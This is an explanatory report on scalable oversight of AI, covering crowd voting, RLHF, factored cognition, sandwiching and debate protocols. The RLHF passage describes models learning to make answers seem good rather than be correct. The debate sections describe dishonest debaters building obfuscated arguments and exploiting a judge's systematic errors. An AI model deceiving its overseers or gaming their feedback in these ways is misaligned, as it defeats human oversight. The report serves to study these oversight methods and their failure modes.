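# Human computation and crowd evaluation for scalable oversight of AI

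## What human computation is and what AI oversight asks of it

Human computation is a way of organising work in which a program assigns some of its steps to people and combines their answers. Its modern form dates from the 2000s, when computer scientists used it for jobs that software did badly and almost anyone could do well, such as reading smudged print or naming the objects in a photograph. AI developers now depend on it to train and check their systems. They collect many small human judgements of a model's outputs and use them as the standard for which outputs are better. But AI systems produce far more than people can read, and a growing share of it is work that many people cannot assess. The open question is whether more people, better organised, can supply enough correct judgement, and if so, how quickly and at what cost.

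### One word and several readers

In *Human Computation* (2011), a survey of the field, Quinn and Bederson trace the current sense of the term to Luis von Ahn's 2005 doctoral thesis. They drew two conditions from the definitions then in use. The problem must be one that a computer might someday solve, and the system must direct the people's work. Wikipedia fails the second condition because its editors decide for themselves which articles to write. In crowdsourcing, a related idea, an organisation uses an open call to offer the public a job that an employee used to do. Translation can be both human computation and crowdsourcing, since machines and professionals already do it.

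*reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) describes an especially clear example of the procedure. Websites were using a test called a CAPTCHA, which asked visitors to type distorted characters, to keep automated programs away. The researchers replaced the random characters with words that scanning software could not read in old books and newspapers.

Two text-recognition programs read the scanned page. The system marks a word as suspicious if the programs disagree on it or if it is missing from the English dictionary. It then distorts the suspicious word further and shows it to a visitor next to a control word, one whose answer it already has. The visitor types both. If the visitor gets the control word right, the system records the other answer as a plausible guess. Each human guess counts as one vote and each software reading as half a vote, and a spelling needs 2.5 votes to win.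 Two people who agree with each other and with one of the programs therefore settle a word, and so do three people who agree with each other but with neither program. If visitors disagree, the system shows the word to more people. About 68 per cent of words needed only two people, and about 4 per cent needed six or more.

Nobody looks up the right answer. The control word screens out machines and careless typists, and after that, reCAPTCHA treats agreement as a substitute for correctness. To test how well this works, the researchers had two professionals transcribe 50 articles from the *New York Times* archive, 24,080 words in all. reCAPTCHA got 99.1 per cent of the words right, against 83.5 per cent for one recognition program on its own. reCAPTCHA's most common errors arose before any visitor saw a word, when the software divided the page wrongly or skipped something, so visitors' votes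 could not correct them.

The professional transcription served as the ground truth, the answer that counts as correct when researchers score judgements, but it had 189 errors, almost as many as reCAPTCHA's 216. The researchers corrected it where it disagreed with reCAPTCHA and was wrong, so a mistake that appeared in both versions would have been counted as correct.

People can also agree for reasons unrelated to the item they are supposed to be judging. In the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish presented in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), two strangers who cannot communicate see the same picture and score points when they type the same word, which becomes a label for the picture. The labels were good. When 15 outside raters each looked at 20 pictures with six labels apiece, they found on average only about 0.1 labels per picture that had nothing to do with it. But *Rethinking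 the ESP Game* describes a program that played without looking at the pictures. It guessed the next likely word from the labels already attached, and it matched its human partner on 69 per cent of images. Two players can therefore agree because both type what people usually type. In image search this produces a dull label, but in AI oversight it is a serious hazard. This report calls it shared error, meaning a mistake that many judges make on the same item, so that a vote does not remove it.

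### Calling people from code

People do the work in games and CAPTCHAs for free, but each game or CAPTCHA has to be designed for its task. In November 2005, Amazon offered an alternative that could be used for many different tasks. Amazon Web Services' *Announcing Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2005) proposed reversing the usual roles of people and computers, so that a program could send a task to a person and get the result back.

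Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera, both of Amazon, explained the mechanics in ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers. A developer writes a small self-contained question ("Is there a dog in this picture?"), sets a price and loads the question through code. Crowd workers find it on a web page and answer it. These are people who take paid tasks through an online platform, usually without expertise in them. The developer's software handles the exchange like a call to any remote machine. The developer also chooses how many different workers see each question. If five do, the program can accept an answer as soon as three agree. This is a simple case of aggregation, the rule that turns several people's judgements into one. Barr and Cabrera observe that when no answer wins, the question is often ambiguous.

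Payment attracts people who want the most money for the least effort. One common defence works like the control word: the developer mixes in questions with known answers and drops the workers who fail them. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama and colleagues, 2022) points out that even a worker who is almost always wrong can be useful. In one mail-sorting task, some people ticked "junk" when the instructions said to tick "normal", and reversing their answers recovered the right ones. Both methods require questions that somebody can already answer.

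In August 2026 Amazon announced that it would close Mechanical Turk on 30 September, after 21 years. Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026) names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the newer companies that recruit people to train models. It also mentions a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland in which as many as 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers used AI models to do their tasks, so developers who pay for human judgements may be getting AI output instead.

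### Producing, judging and preferring

One early Mechanical Turk application had one worker translate a French passage into English and another check the translation. Barr and Cabrera note that many people who can check a translation could not have written it. Much of the hope for human oversight of AI depends on this difference. If judging an answer takes less skill than producing it, people can supervise systems that outperform them.

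Now suppose that both translations are accurate and the worker has to say which reads better. This question has no right answer. Two workers who disagree about style may both be reporting their own taste faithfully, whereas if they disagree about accuracy, at least one of them is mistaken. The developer learns from a majority vote what this particular group likes, and a different group might like the other version.

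AI developers mostly collect preference labels, records of which of two outputs a person thinks is better. These labels mix accuracy with taste. Someone comparing two answers about the dose of a medicine weighs whether the dose is right along with tone, length and clarity, but the label records only which answer they chose.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the training method that uses these clicks. In outline it goes like this:

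1. Developers start with a language model that already writes fluently, usually after extra training on example answers. People wrote many of those examples, so they enter here as producers.
2. The developers feed the model a large set of prompts and have it generate two or more outputs for each.
3. People read the outputs side by side and mark the better one. This is the main human step, and it yields the preference labels.
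4. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people will prefer.
5. A training program adjusts the first model until it produces outputs that the reward model scores highly. People see at most a sample of them.

In step 4 the reward model gives each output a number, r. The usual formula turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

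Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities best fit the recorded clicks. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so if the people in step 3 regularly pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the reward model will score confidence above accuracy, and step 5 will produce more answers that are confident but wrong.

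### Two shortages

Scalable oversight means methods of giving correct feedback on AI outputs that are too many or too difficult for unaided people to judge. Quantity and difficulty are separate problems, and it is easy to present a solution to one as if it solved the other.

The first difficulty is volume. If a service answers 100 million questions a day and a reader can check one answer a minute over an eight-hour shift, reading everything would take about 208,000 readers. This is a problem of money and management, and hiring relieves it directly. Developers can also get by with fewer judgements by checking a sample or training a reward model, though a sample of one answer in a thousand will miss most rare failures. reCAPTCHA is an encouraging precedent, since its users deciphered more than 440 million words in its first year, a few seconds at a time.

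The other shortage is of judges who can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A thousand people who cannot follow a flawed proof can only judge whether it looks like a proof. Planting questions with known answers to check the judges no longer helps much either, because nobody has answers for the hard cases.

More people can help with this second problem only if some further condition holds. They might make different mistakes, which a vote would cancel out. A few of them might know the answer, and the aggregation rule might be able to find those few. The work might break into pieces that an ordinary person can handle, or an assistant might raise an ordinary person's judgement to an expert's level. A large crowd doesn't guarantee any of these conditions, so researchers have to show that one holds for each task.

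### Splitting the work, then imitating the group

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, bet on factored cognition, which means solving a hard task by splitting it into small parts that people can do without seeing the whole.

Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* treats human computation as a problem in algorithm design. In its setup, a helpful person, H, has 15 minutes to read a piece of text and type a reply, then leaves for good. An algorithm f takes a task x and a number n, makes up to n calls to people like H, and assembles their replies into a solution f(x, n). Each person's job can be very small, such as saying whether two sentences imply a third or naming one way the first step of a plan could go wrong. Ought asks whether f can accomplish things that H cannot, and whether its solutions keep improving as n grows. To isolate that question, Ought assumes that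 everyone is well motivated and has the same background knowledge. Real crowd workers satisfy neither assumption.

In a talk from the same project, Ought (2018) described how this would look to the people involved. Each person opens a workspace containing one question. They can answer it, write notes, or ask sub-questions, each of which goes to a different person with their own workspace. They pass on long material as a pointer, a reference the next person can open, so they can ask about a whole book without pasting it in. The questions form a tree, which grows quickly. If everyone asks five sub-questions and the tree runs six levels below the first question, it contains 19,531 workspaces. At 15 minutes each, that comes to nearly 4,900 hours of work on one question.

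The main question is whether thinking can be divided in this way at all. Cost matters less, because Ought never planned to run such trees on people indefinitely. Ought's own example of a hard case is a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has solved many easier problems and built up concepts. People who each work for only 15 minutes would have to write all of that down for one another, and the speaker admitted that he did not quite see how they could.

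Factored evaluation is a more modest version that splits only the checking. Someone outside the group produces the answer, and each member checks one part of it. This may be easier for the group, for the same reason that checking a translation is easier than writing one.

The larger proposal behind factored cognition is iterated amplification, by Paul Christiano, who sat on Ought's board. It alternates between two steps. In the first, a person answers a question with the help of many copies of an assistant model, handing out sub-questions and combining the replies. If splitting the question works, this slow group does better than either the person or the assistant alone. In the second step, developers train the assistant to reproduce the group's answers quickly. The person then gets copies of the improved assistant, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle is supposed to improve the system's answers,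 while the person still contributes only a single step of reasoning.

Ought argues for this indirect approach because the direct ones have limits. A model that copies human solutions is limited to the quality humans can reach, while one rewarded for solutions that seem good, which is roughly what RLHF does, gets better at making solutions seem good. Iterated amplification avoids both limits only if hard problems can be broken into small steps and the imitation is faithful. Ought itself warned that when software imitates people's actions in a workspace, even a fairly low rate of misplaced actions could cascade.

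### Testing oversight where experts can keep score

None of these methods can be tested on outputs that nobody can judge, because there would be no way to tell whether the method had worked. Sandwiching is an experimental design that avoids this problem by using tasks that some people can already judge.

The researchers choose a subject in which a model knows more than the participants do, but experts can still determine the right answers. For example, they could use difficult medical questions, with physicians as the experts and people without medical training as the participants. The participants try to reach correct answers with the model's help, under whatever rules the researchers want to test, and without contact with the experts. They may question the model, ask it to criticise itself or have it argue both sides. Afterwards, the researchers score the results against the experts' answers.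 They also need scores for the participants working alone and for the model working alone. Without the model's own score, a group that copied the model would look like a success. The results would favour a method if participants using it beat both of these scores and came close to the experts.

The design has to assume that a method that works where experts can check will also work where they cannot. Other kinds of evidence have different limitations.

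| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Under which assumptions voting or splitting work yields correct answers | Whether real people and real tasks meet those assumptions |
| Controlled experiments, including sandwiching | Whether one way of organising judges gives more correct answers than another | Whether the gain survives on tasks that no expert can score |
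| Comparisons of annotators | How often crowd workers, experts and AI judges (models in the judge's role) agree | Whether the answer they agree on is right |
| Records of trained AI systems | How a model behaves after training on crowd judgements | How much of that behaviour the judgements caused, when developers changed other things too |
| Observation of open platforms | What large numbers of volunteers choose when they vote freely | Whether they chose the more accurate answer, or speak for anyone else |
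| Price and time data | What a judgement costs and how long it takes | Whether the judgement is correct |

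## Theory: what pooling and dividing human judgements can guarantee

The simplest form of aggregation is a majority vote. The theorem behind it comes from the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 essay on the decisions of juries and assemblies. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and that every judge has the same probability p of picking the right one. It also assumes that the judges err independently, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. If p is above one half, a larger jury is more likely to be right, and a large enough jury is almost certain to be. If p is below one half, a large enough jury is almost certain to be wrong.

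### What a vote adds

Take five judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time. Their majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right. There are ten ways to choose which three are right and five ways to choose which four, so the probability is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

The same sum for other juries gives the middle columns below.

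| Judges | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 40% of the time | Effective number of judges at a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 1 |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 2.8 |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 4.3 |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 4.8 |

Enough judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin, can reach 98 per cent accuracy by voting. But a developer seldom knows which column applies. Testing a crowd on questions with known answers measures its average accuracy, but the crowd may be right 90 per cent of the time on easy items and 30 per cent of the time on hard ones. A vote of five then raises accuracy to 99 per cent on the easy items and lowers it to 16 per cent on the hard ones, which are the items the developer wanted help with.

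### Judges who make the same mistakes

The last column of the table drops the assumption that judges err independently. That assumption fails when judges went to the same schools, read the same misleading sentence or consult the same AI model. Statisticians measure the overlap by a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always err together. The share of votes for the right answer then varies from question to question as much as it would with a smaller number of independent judges:

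effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.2 the limit is five. A vote of 101 people is then about as steady as a vote of 4.8 independent judges, and adding another thousand people makes it almost no steadier.

Even this is generous, because a vote can be steady and wrong. Two collections of questions can have the same average accuracy among judges, 60 per cent, and the same correlation, about 0.2, yet produce very different results when a large crowd votes. In the first collection, half of the questions are easy, and 82 per cent of judges get them right. The other half are deceptive, and only 38 per cent get them right. A very large crowd gets every easy question right and every deceptive one wrong, so it scores 50 per cent, which is worse than asking one person. In the second collection, 71 per cent of judges are right on 80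 per cent of the questions, and 16 per cent are right on the rest, so the large crowd scores 80 per cent. The scores differ because the collections have different shares of questions that most people get wrong, and adding votes doesn't change those shares.

Panels of AI judges run into this limit quickly. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of the ten three-member panels that five small language models can form marked answers right or wrong with 89.61 per cent accuracy. This was only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, because the top judges share most of their mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues gave most members of a panel the same false belief. Majority voting preserved it, and larger panels did not help.

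### Weighting judges by their record

In Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021), *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, majority voting appears as the simplest rule and a widely used one, with a known weakness: it can fail when only a handful of very accurate workers give the right answer. A better rule would find those workers and listen to them. That is easy if the developer can test everyone on questions with known answers. In 1979 Dawid and Skene, two statisticians interested in clinicians who assess the same patients, published a method that needs no known answers at all. It estimates the workers' error rates and the true labels together:

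1. Give every item a provisional label, usually the majority's answer.
2. For each worker, count how often they gave each answer to items with each provisional label. The result is a small table of error rates. A worker might pass 90 per cent of the sound proofs but also 40 per cent of the flawed ones. Count, too, how common each label is.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label for every item. Start from how common the label is, then multiply by the probability that each worker, given their error rates, would have answered as they did. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
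4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose that sound and flawed proofs are equally common. Ann is right 90 per cent of the time about either kind, while Ben and Carl are each right 60 per cent of the time. Ann marks a proof as sound, and Ben and Carl mark it as flawed. Ann's answer multiplies the odds of "sound" by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Ben's and Carl's answers each multiply them by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The odds come to 4 to 1, so the proof is probably sound, and Ann's answer outweighs the other two. The calculation also reverses the answers of a worker who is nearly always wrong, with no need to spot them first as in the mail-sorting task.

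Multiplying the workers' probabilities in step 3 is valid only if the workers err independently once the true label is fixed. Shared errors break this assumption. Suppose seven of ten workers have the same misconception, which leads them to the wrong answer on a quarter of the items, and all other answers are right. The provisional labels match the seven workers' answers on every item, so step 2 gives the seven a perfect record and scores the other three, who made no mistakes, as wrong a quarter of the time. Step 3 then gives the three less weight, and the procedure settles on the wrong labels with more confidence than a plain vote would give. The answers alone cannot correct this, because they are consistent with either group being wrong, and the method selects the explanation with fewer errors. Newer versions, including one that Hettiachchi and colleagues describe in which a worker's expertise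 varies by topic, do better when people differ in what they know. To correct a misconception that most workers share, a developer needs some items whose answers come from another source.

### Asking judges to predict the vote

In 2017 Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed asking each judge both to answer and to predict how other people will answer. Their rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets more votes than the judges predicted, even if it is in the minority.

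One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is the state's famous city. Suppose 65 per cent answer yes and expect 20 per cent of people to answer no. The other 35 per cent answer no, but they know how tempting the mistake is, so they expect only 30 per cent of people to agree with them. The average prediction for "no" is then 23.5 per cent, but the actual vote is 35 per cent, so the correct answer is surprisingly popular.

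This works because each judge is unsure whether Philadelphia is the capital. If it is not, 35 per cent of people would say no, compared with perhaps 10 per cent if it is. Judges who give some weight to both possibilities predict a figure between 10 and 35 per cent, so the actual vote for the right answer, 35 per cent, is higher than the average prediction.

The argument holds only if judges answer honestly and roughly agree on how people would vote in each situation, and if the right answer attracts more votes than it would if it were false. Each of these conditions can fail. If the people who knew about Harrisburg thought the fact was common knowledge and expected 90 per cent to say no, the average prediction for no would rise to 44.5 per cent and the rule would pick Philadelphia. And if no judge can tell a flawed proof from a sound one, there is no informed minority for the rule to pick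 out. The rule can therefore correct a shared error only when some judges have avoided it and recognise that others have not.

### Experts who can each rule out one answer

Sometimes nobody knows the whole answer but many people know part of it. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the illness is not heart-related. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses judgements that rule out an answer in this way to measure how often an AI system is right, without collecting a full set of correct answers.

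Their method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options, each belonging to one specialist's field. For every question the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in their field. A yes supplies the correct answer, and a no rules out one option. The developer then checks how often the system chose the option that the specialist ruled out. Call that rate q, and call the system's unknown accuracy A. When the system is right, it never picks the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and because the specialist was chosen at random, the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of them. So

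q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), which rearranges to A = 1 − (K − 1)q

With four options and a system that picks the ruled-out option 10 per cent of the time, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. (Yin and colleagues write the formula in terms of answers that avoid the ruled-out option, which comes to the same thing.)

A denial carries less information than a correct answer, so an equally precise estimate takes 1 + (K − 2)/A denials for each full answer, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. With four options and 70 per cent accuracy, that is 1 + 2/0.7, or about 3.9. The developer needs fewer specialists than this suggests, because a quarter of them will say yes and so provide a correct answer. Counting those answers too, the developer has to ask about 2.25 specialists to learn as much as from one person who could answer the whole question. Yin and colleagues give two formulas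 for combining both kinds of label.

Random assignment satisfies the assumption that every wrong option is equally likely to come up, but it does not correct for specialists' mistakes. If specialists wrongly deny one in ten of the cases that belong to their field, about 3 per cent of the denials rule out the correct answer. A system that is right 70 per cent of the time will then pick the ruled-out option more often than it would if every denial were correct, and the formula will give its accuracy as 64 per cent. The method also yields only an average over many questions. Yin and colleagues use that average to choose among designs for AI agents, but a developer cannot use it to determine whether a particular answer is right.

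### Splitting an argument into steps

In partitioned supervision, each expert still looks at the whole question. Factored evaluation gives each judge only one piece of an answer, so the main concern becomes how errors build up.

Suppose an argument has 20 steps and holds only if all of them do. Each of 20 people checks a different step, and the group accepts the argument only if every step passes. If each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a valid step, the group accepts a sound argument with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so it rejects most sound arguments.

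Voting can fix this, but it takes 100 judgements instead of 20. With five independent judges on each step, the majority wrongly rejects a valid step only about 0.12 per cent of the time, and the whole argument is accepted with probability 98 per cent. This works only if the judges' mistakes are independent. If 2 per cent of valid steps look wrong to nearly everybody, a valid argument of 20 steps has at most a 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent, chance of being accepted, however many people vote on each step.

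False arguments cause the opposite problem. If the one flawed step looks fine to most people, so that each judge spots the flaw 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five judges catches it only about 32 per cent of the time.

### Checking one branch

In debate, two experts or models argue for opposing answers before a judge. In the recursive form, the judge looks at only one branch of the argument. One debater breaks its answer into subclaims, the opponent picks the one it disputes, and the first debater breaks that one down. They continue until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle directly. A tree like Ought's, with five sub-questions at each point and six levels, has 15,625 questions at the bottom, and the judge of a debate with that shape answers only one of them.

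*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a piece of software. The reviewing model claims that a function returns the wrong value, and the coding model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to an outside library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can look up the version number without having read the rest of the code.

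Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge with modest computing power can decide any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time.

Eight years later, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) worked out how much of such a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and the other either accepts the results or points to an operation that is wrong. The judge reads the location of that operation, which takes log₂(s) bits if there are s operations, and then three more bits for its two inputs and claimed output. The total is 23 bits for a computation of about a million operations. The judge cannot read much less than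 this, because any protocol of this kind needs roughly log₂(n) bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the input. Letting the judge choose at random what to read does not help in the cases that matter most.

These results rest on two strong assumptions. The judge never misreads anything, and the debaters are all-powerful, so an honest debater can always find the faulty step.

The judge's mistakes matter more here than under random checking. If one valid step in 20 looks wrong to the judge, a random check lands on such a step one time in 20, but a dishonest opponent who knows the judge's weakness can steer the debate to one every time. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata which shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. The paper suggests diverse juries as a remedy, though these would not help if all the jurors had the same blind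 spot.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Experiments with human debaters cast doubt on the other assumption, that an honest debater can always find the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error, and the argument is too long to search. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

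Their simplest example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick mathematical test shows that the number has factors without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing in two steps that there is no prime factor below some value X and none above it. At least one step must be false, but to identify which, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and widely used encryption is secure only if nobody can do that. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again, and the honest debater faces the same problem.

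Barnes and Christiano found that the problem goes well beyond that particular trick, which a judge might learn to distrust. They could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. In their method, the debater starts with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true. The debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats the procedure on the subclaim. After enough rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

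To the judge, this looks like an honest debate. One side makes a long argument and puts the chance of a flaw close to zero, while the other says there is probably a flaw but can't point to it. The steps that the judge checks all turn out to be correct if the argument is honest, and almost all do if it is dishonest. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only when random checking would probably expose a flaw, either because the argument is small or because overturning it would take many errors. They also thought that many important decisions have no such argument behind them.

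### Making one side put numbers on its doubts

One solution is to make the debaters write out the complete argument in advance, in a form that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate, which requires this and ensures that an honest debater can always win with a feasible amount of computation. In the software example, the debaters would have to document every piece of the code. The judge's work stays small, but the debaters' work grows to the size of the whole tree.

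Prover–estimator debate, the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation*, keeps the short path through the tree but changes the opponent's job. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims as before. The opponent, now called the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to say which one is false. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the next question, and a person judges the one at the bottom of the tree. The prover is rewarded only if it named the right direction, and the reward grows with the estimator's error.

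Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover has to pick one to bet on and will most likely pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same thing one level down, the error falls to about 0.01. Hiding the flaw from both sides no longer helps the prover, because a prover who can't find the flaw can't show that the estimates are wrong.

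The guarantee for honest provers requires that the prover can answer every subquestion it raises and that its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, however the errors combine.

If two-thirds of studies support a drug, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong to reverse the majority. The argument that most studies support the drug has ρ = 4. An argument of 20 steps that must all hold has ρ = 20, because a 1 per cent doubt about each step can add up to a 20 per cent doubt about the conclusion. Debate's guarantees are therefore weakest for the step-by-step arguments in which errors compound fastest.

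An honest estimator can still defeat a false argument that is unstable, but the protocol also rejects unstable arguments that are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that people should distrust any argument that depends on getting many imprecise judgements exactly right.

The remaining conditions are demanding. The amount of computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2 to the power of three times the number of subclaims per step, which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten. The guarantee covers the average question, so individual answers can still be wrong. With ρ = 4 and six levels, guaranteeing that a trained prover answers 90 per cent of questions correctly requires each of the two conditions to hold on all but about one question in 800,000. The theorem also calls for some care, because an earlier version of the paper defined stability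 in a way that made its main result wrong. Three of the later authors found and repaired the error, and the July 2026 revision has the corrected definition.

### How many judgements an honest opponent needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the betting with a simpler procedure. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. The other, Bob, calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors among them. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit agreed in advance, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, so he doesn't need to know which one is false. The debate then moves down to the subclaim he picked.

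The studies example shows why this is enough. If Alice says that two-thirds of the studies support the drug and in truth most do not, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as supporting it must be false claims. Picking one of the studies she counts at random therefore catches her with probability at least 1/4. In general, the probability is at least 1/ρ at each level and 1/ρ^d after d levels, where ρ measures the same property as stability. This bound holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. Both properties are improvements on prover–estimator debate.

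Bob has to repeat the debate because he seldom catches a false claim in one run. With ρ = 4 and three levels, his chance per run is 1 in 64, so he needs 191 runs to catch a false claim with 95 per cent probability. That takes 191 human judgements, whereas the full tree would have 970,299 questions at the bottom if each claim rested on 99 studies. But if every subclaim has to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims, and repeating the debate takes no less work than reading the whole tree.

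Li and colleagues also proved that any protocol needs on the order of ρ^d judgements if human judgement is a black box, which the protocol can query but not look inside. Barnes and Christiano's hunch about small or robust arguments is now close to a theorem. In the other result, 23 bits could be enough because it assumes an opponent who can always find the flaw. When nobody can, people have to search for it by sampling, which is why this result requires hundreds of judgements.

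### When the person checking makes mistakes

All of these debate results treat the human's verdict as correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows the human to be wrong. In its model, one AI system argues for a claim and a person tests it with a series of small checks. The person rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it once the evidence from passed checks reaches a preset threshold. The threshold caps the probability of ever accepting a false claim, however the AI system adapts its answers.

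More checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but each one also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose a correctly performed check exposes a false claim half the time, and the person performs each check correctly 95 per cent of the time. A false claim then passes a check with probability at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.5, or 52.5 per cent. To keep false acceptances below 5 per cent, the person needs five checks, and a true claim is then accepted with probability at least 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. A 1 per cent limit requires eight checks and lowers that minimum to 66 per cent. These figures assume that the AI system always answers adequately, and the minimum is lower if it sometimes does not.

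Weak checks are much worse. If a conference schedule must meet 20 requirements and breaks one of them, a random check finds the problem one time in 20. The same person would need 62 random checks to reach the 5 per cent limit, and a valid schedule would then be guaranteed only about a 4 per cent chance of getting through. Checking all 20 requirements once would be better.

Splitting a check can still beat doing it in one go if the pieces are much easier. Zhang and colleagues work through a case in which someone has to verify the product of two large tables of numbers. Multiplying the tables by hand is an exact test, but they assume that a person gets it right only 93.8 per cent of the time, so a false result could be accepted in 6.2 per cent of cases, above their 5 per cent target. The alternative is a quick randomised test that catches a wrong product at least half of the time. Five of these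 tests keep false acceptances to 3.3 per cent and still accept at least 91 per cent of true results. The advantage disappears if the full multiplication is half as taxing as they assumed, because it then meets both targets too. They had to assume how taxing either job is for a real person, because their simulations used only language models.

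## Experiments in which groups complete or check complex work in parts

Crowdsourcing researchers were dividing large jobs among strangers well before anyone proposed doing so to oversee AI. Their workers misread instructions, cut corners and copied one another, so the results show how such procedures work when people don't follow them perfectly.

### Taking turns or starting afresh

Programmers who hire several people for one job can have them build on each other's work or work separately. Little (2011), in *Programming with Human Computation*, compared the two approaches on Mechanical Turk. He wrote TurKit, a toolkit for programming such jobs, and used it to run each job both ways with the same number of people. In the iterative version, each worker saw what earlier workers had produced, while in the parallel version everyone started from scratch.

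The first job was to describe a photograph in up to 500 characters. In each version, six workers wrote descriptions for 2 cents each. Five voters, paid a cent each, compared every new description with the best one so far, and in the iterative version the winner became the next writer's starting point. Voting cost 25 cents per photograph and writing cost 12. Across 30 photographs, other workers rated the final descriptions an average of 7.9 out of 10 in the iterative version and 7.4 in the parallel one. The iterative descriptions were also longer, at 336 characters against 241, and Little found that length was enough to explain the gap in ratings. Longer descriptions can hold more facts, so the gain may well be real. But it came mostly from workers adding details, which seldom depends on whether the previous worker was right.

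In the second job, six workers per version each suggested five names for a fictional company, and this was done for six companies. Workers in the iterative version saw earlier suggestions, which raised the average rating. The sixth worker's names scored 6.7, against 6.2 for the parallel version. Yet the parallel version produced the best-rated name for four of the six companies, because its names varied more in quality and included more very good ones as well as more bad ones. Little observed that the iterative version led workers to suggest similar names. When the first worker put "chat" into all five names for an online chat company, the next two did the same, while only three of the 15 corresponding names in the parallel version contained the word.

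The third job is the closest of the three to oversight because it had right answers. In each version, 16 workers tried to read each of 12 passages, which were so blurred that some words were illegible on their own. The program then took the most common guess for each word. The iterative version got 65 per cent of the words right and the parallel version 62 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

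However, the iterative version failed badly on one passage. The text began "Please do not touch anything in this house", but early workers guessed "Please do ask". Later workers filled in the rest to fit, and the sixteenth version was a polite offer of help with 30 per cent of the words right. Several people working alone in the parallel version read the same passage almost perfectly, so the iterative procedure had led workers into a shared error they could have avoided.

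Having people work separately also has a drawback, because a vote can miss correct answers that some of them found. Little calculated that the parallel version would have scored 76 per cent instead of 62 if the program had picked the right word whenever at least one worker had guessed it.

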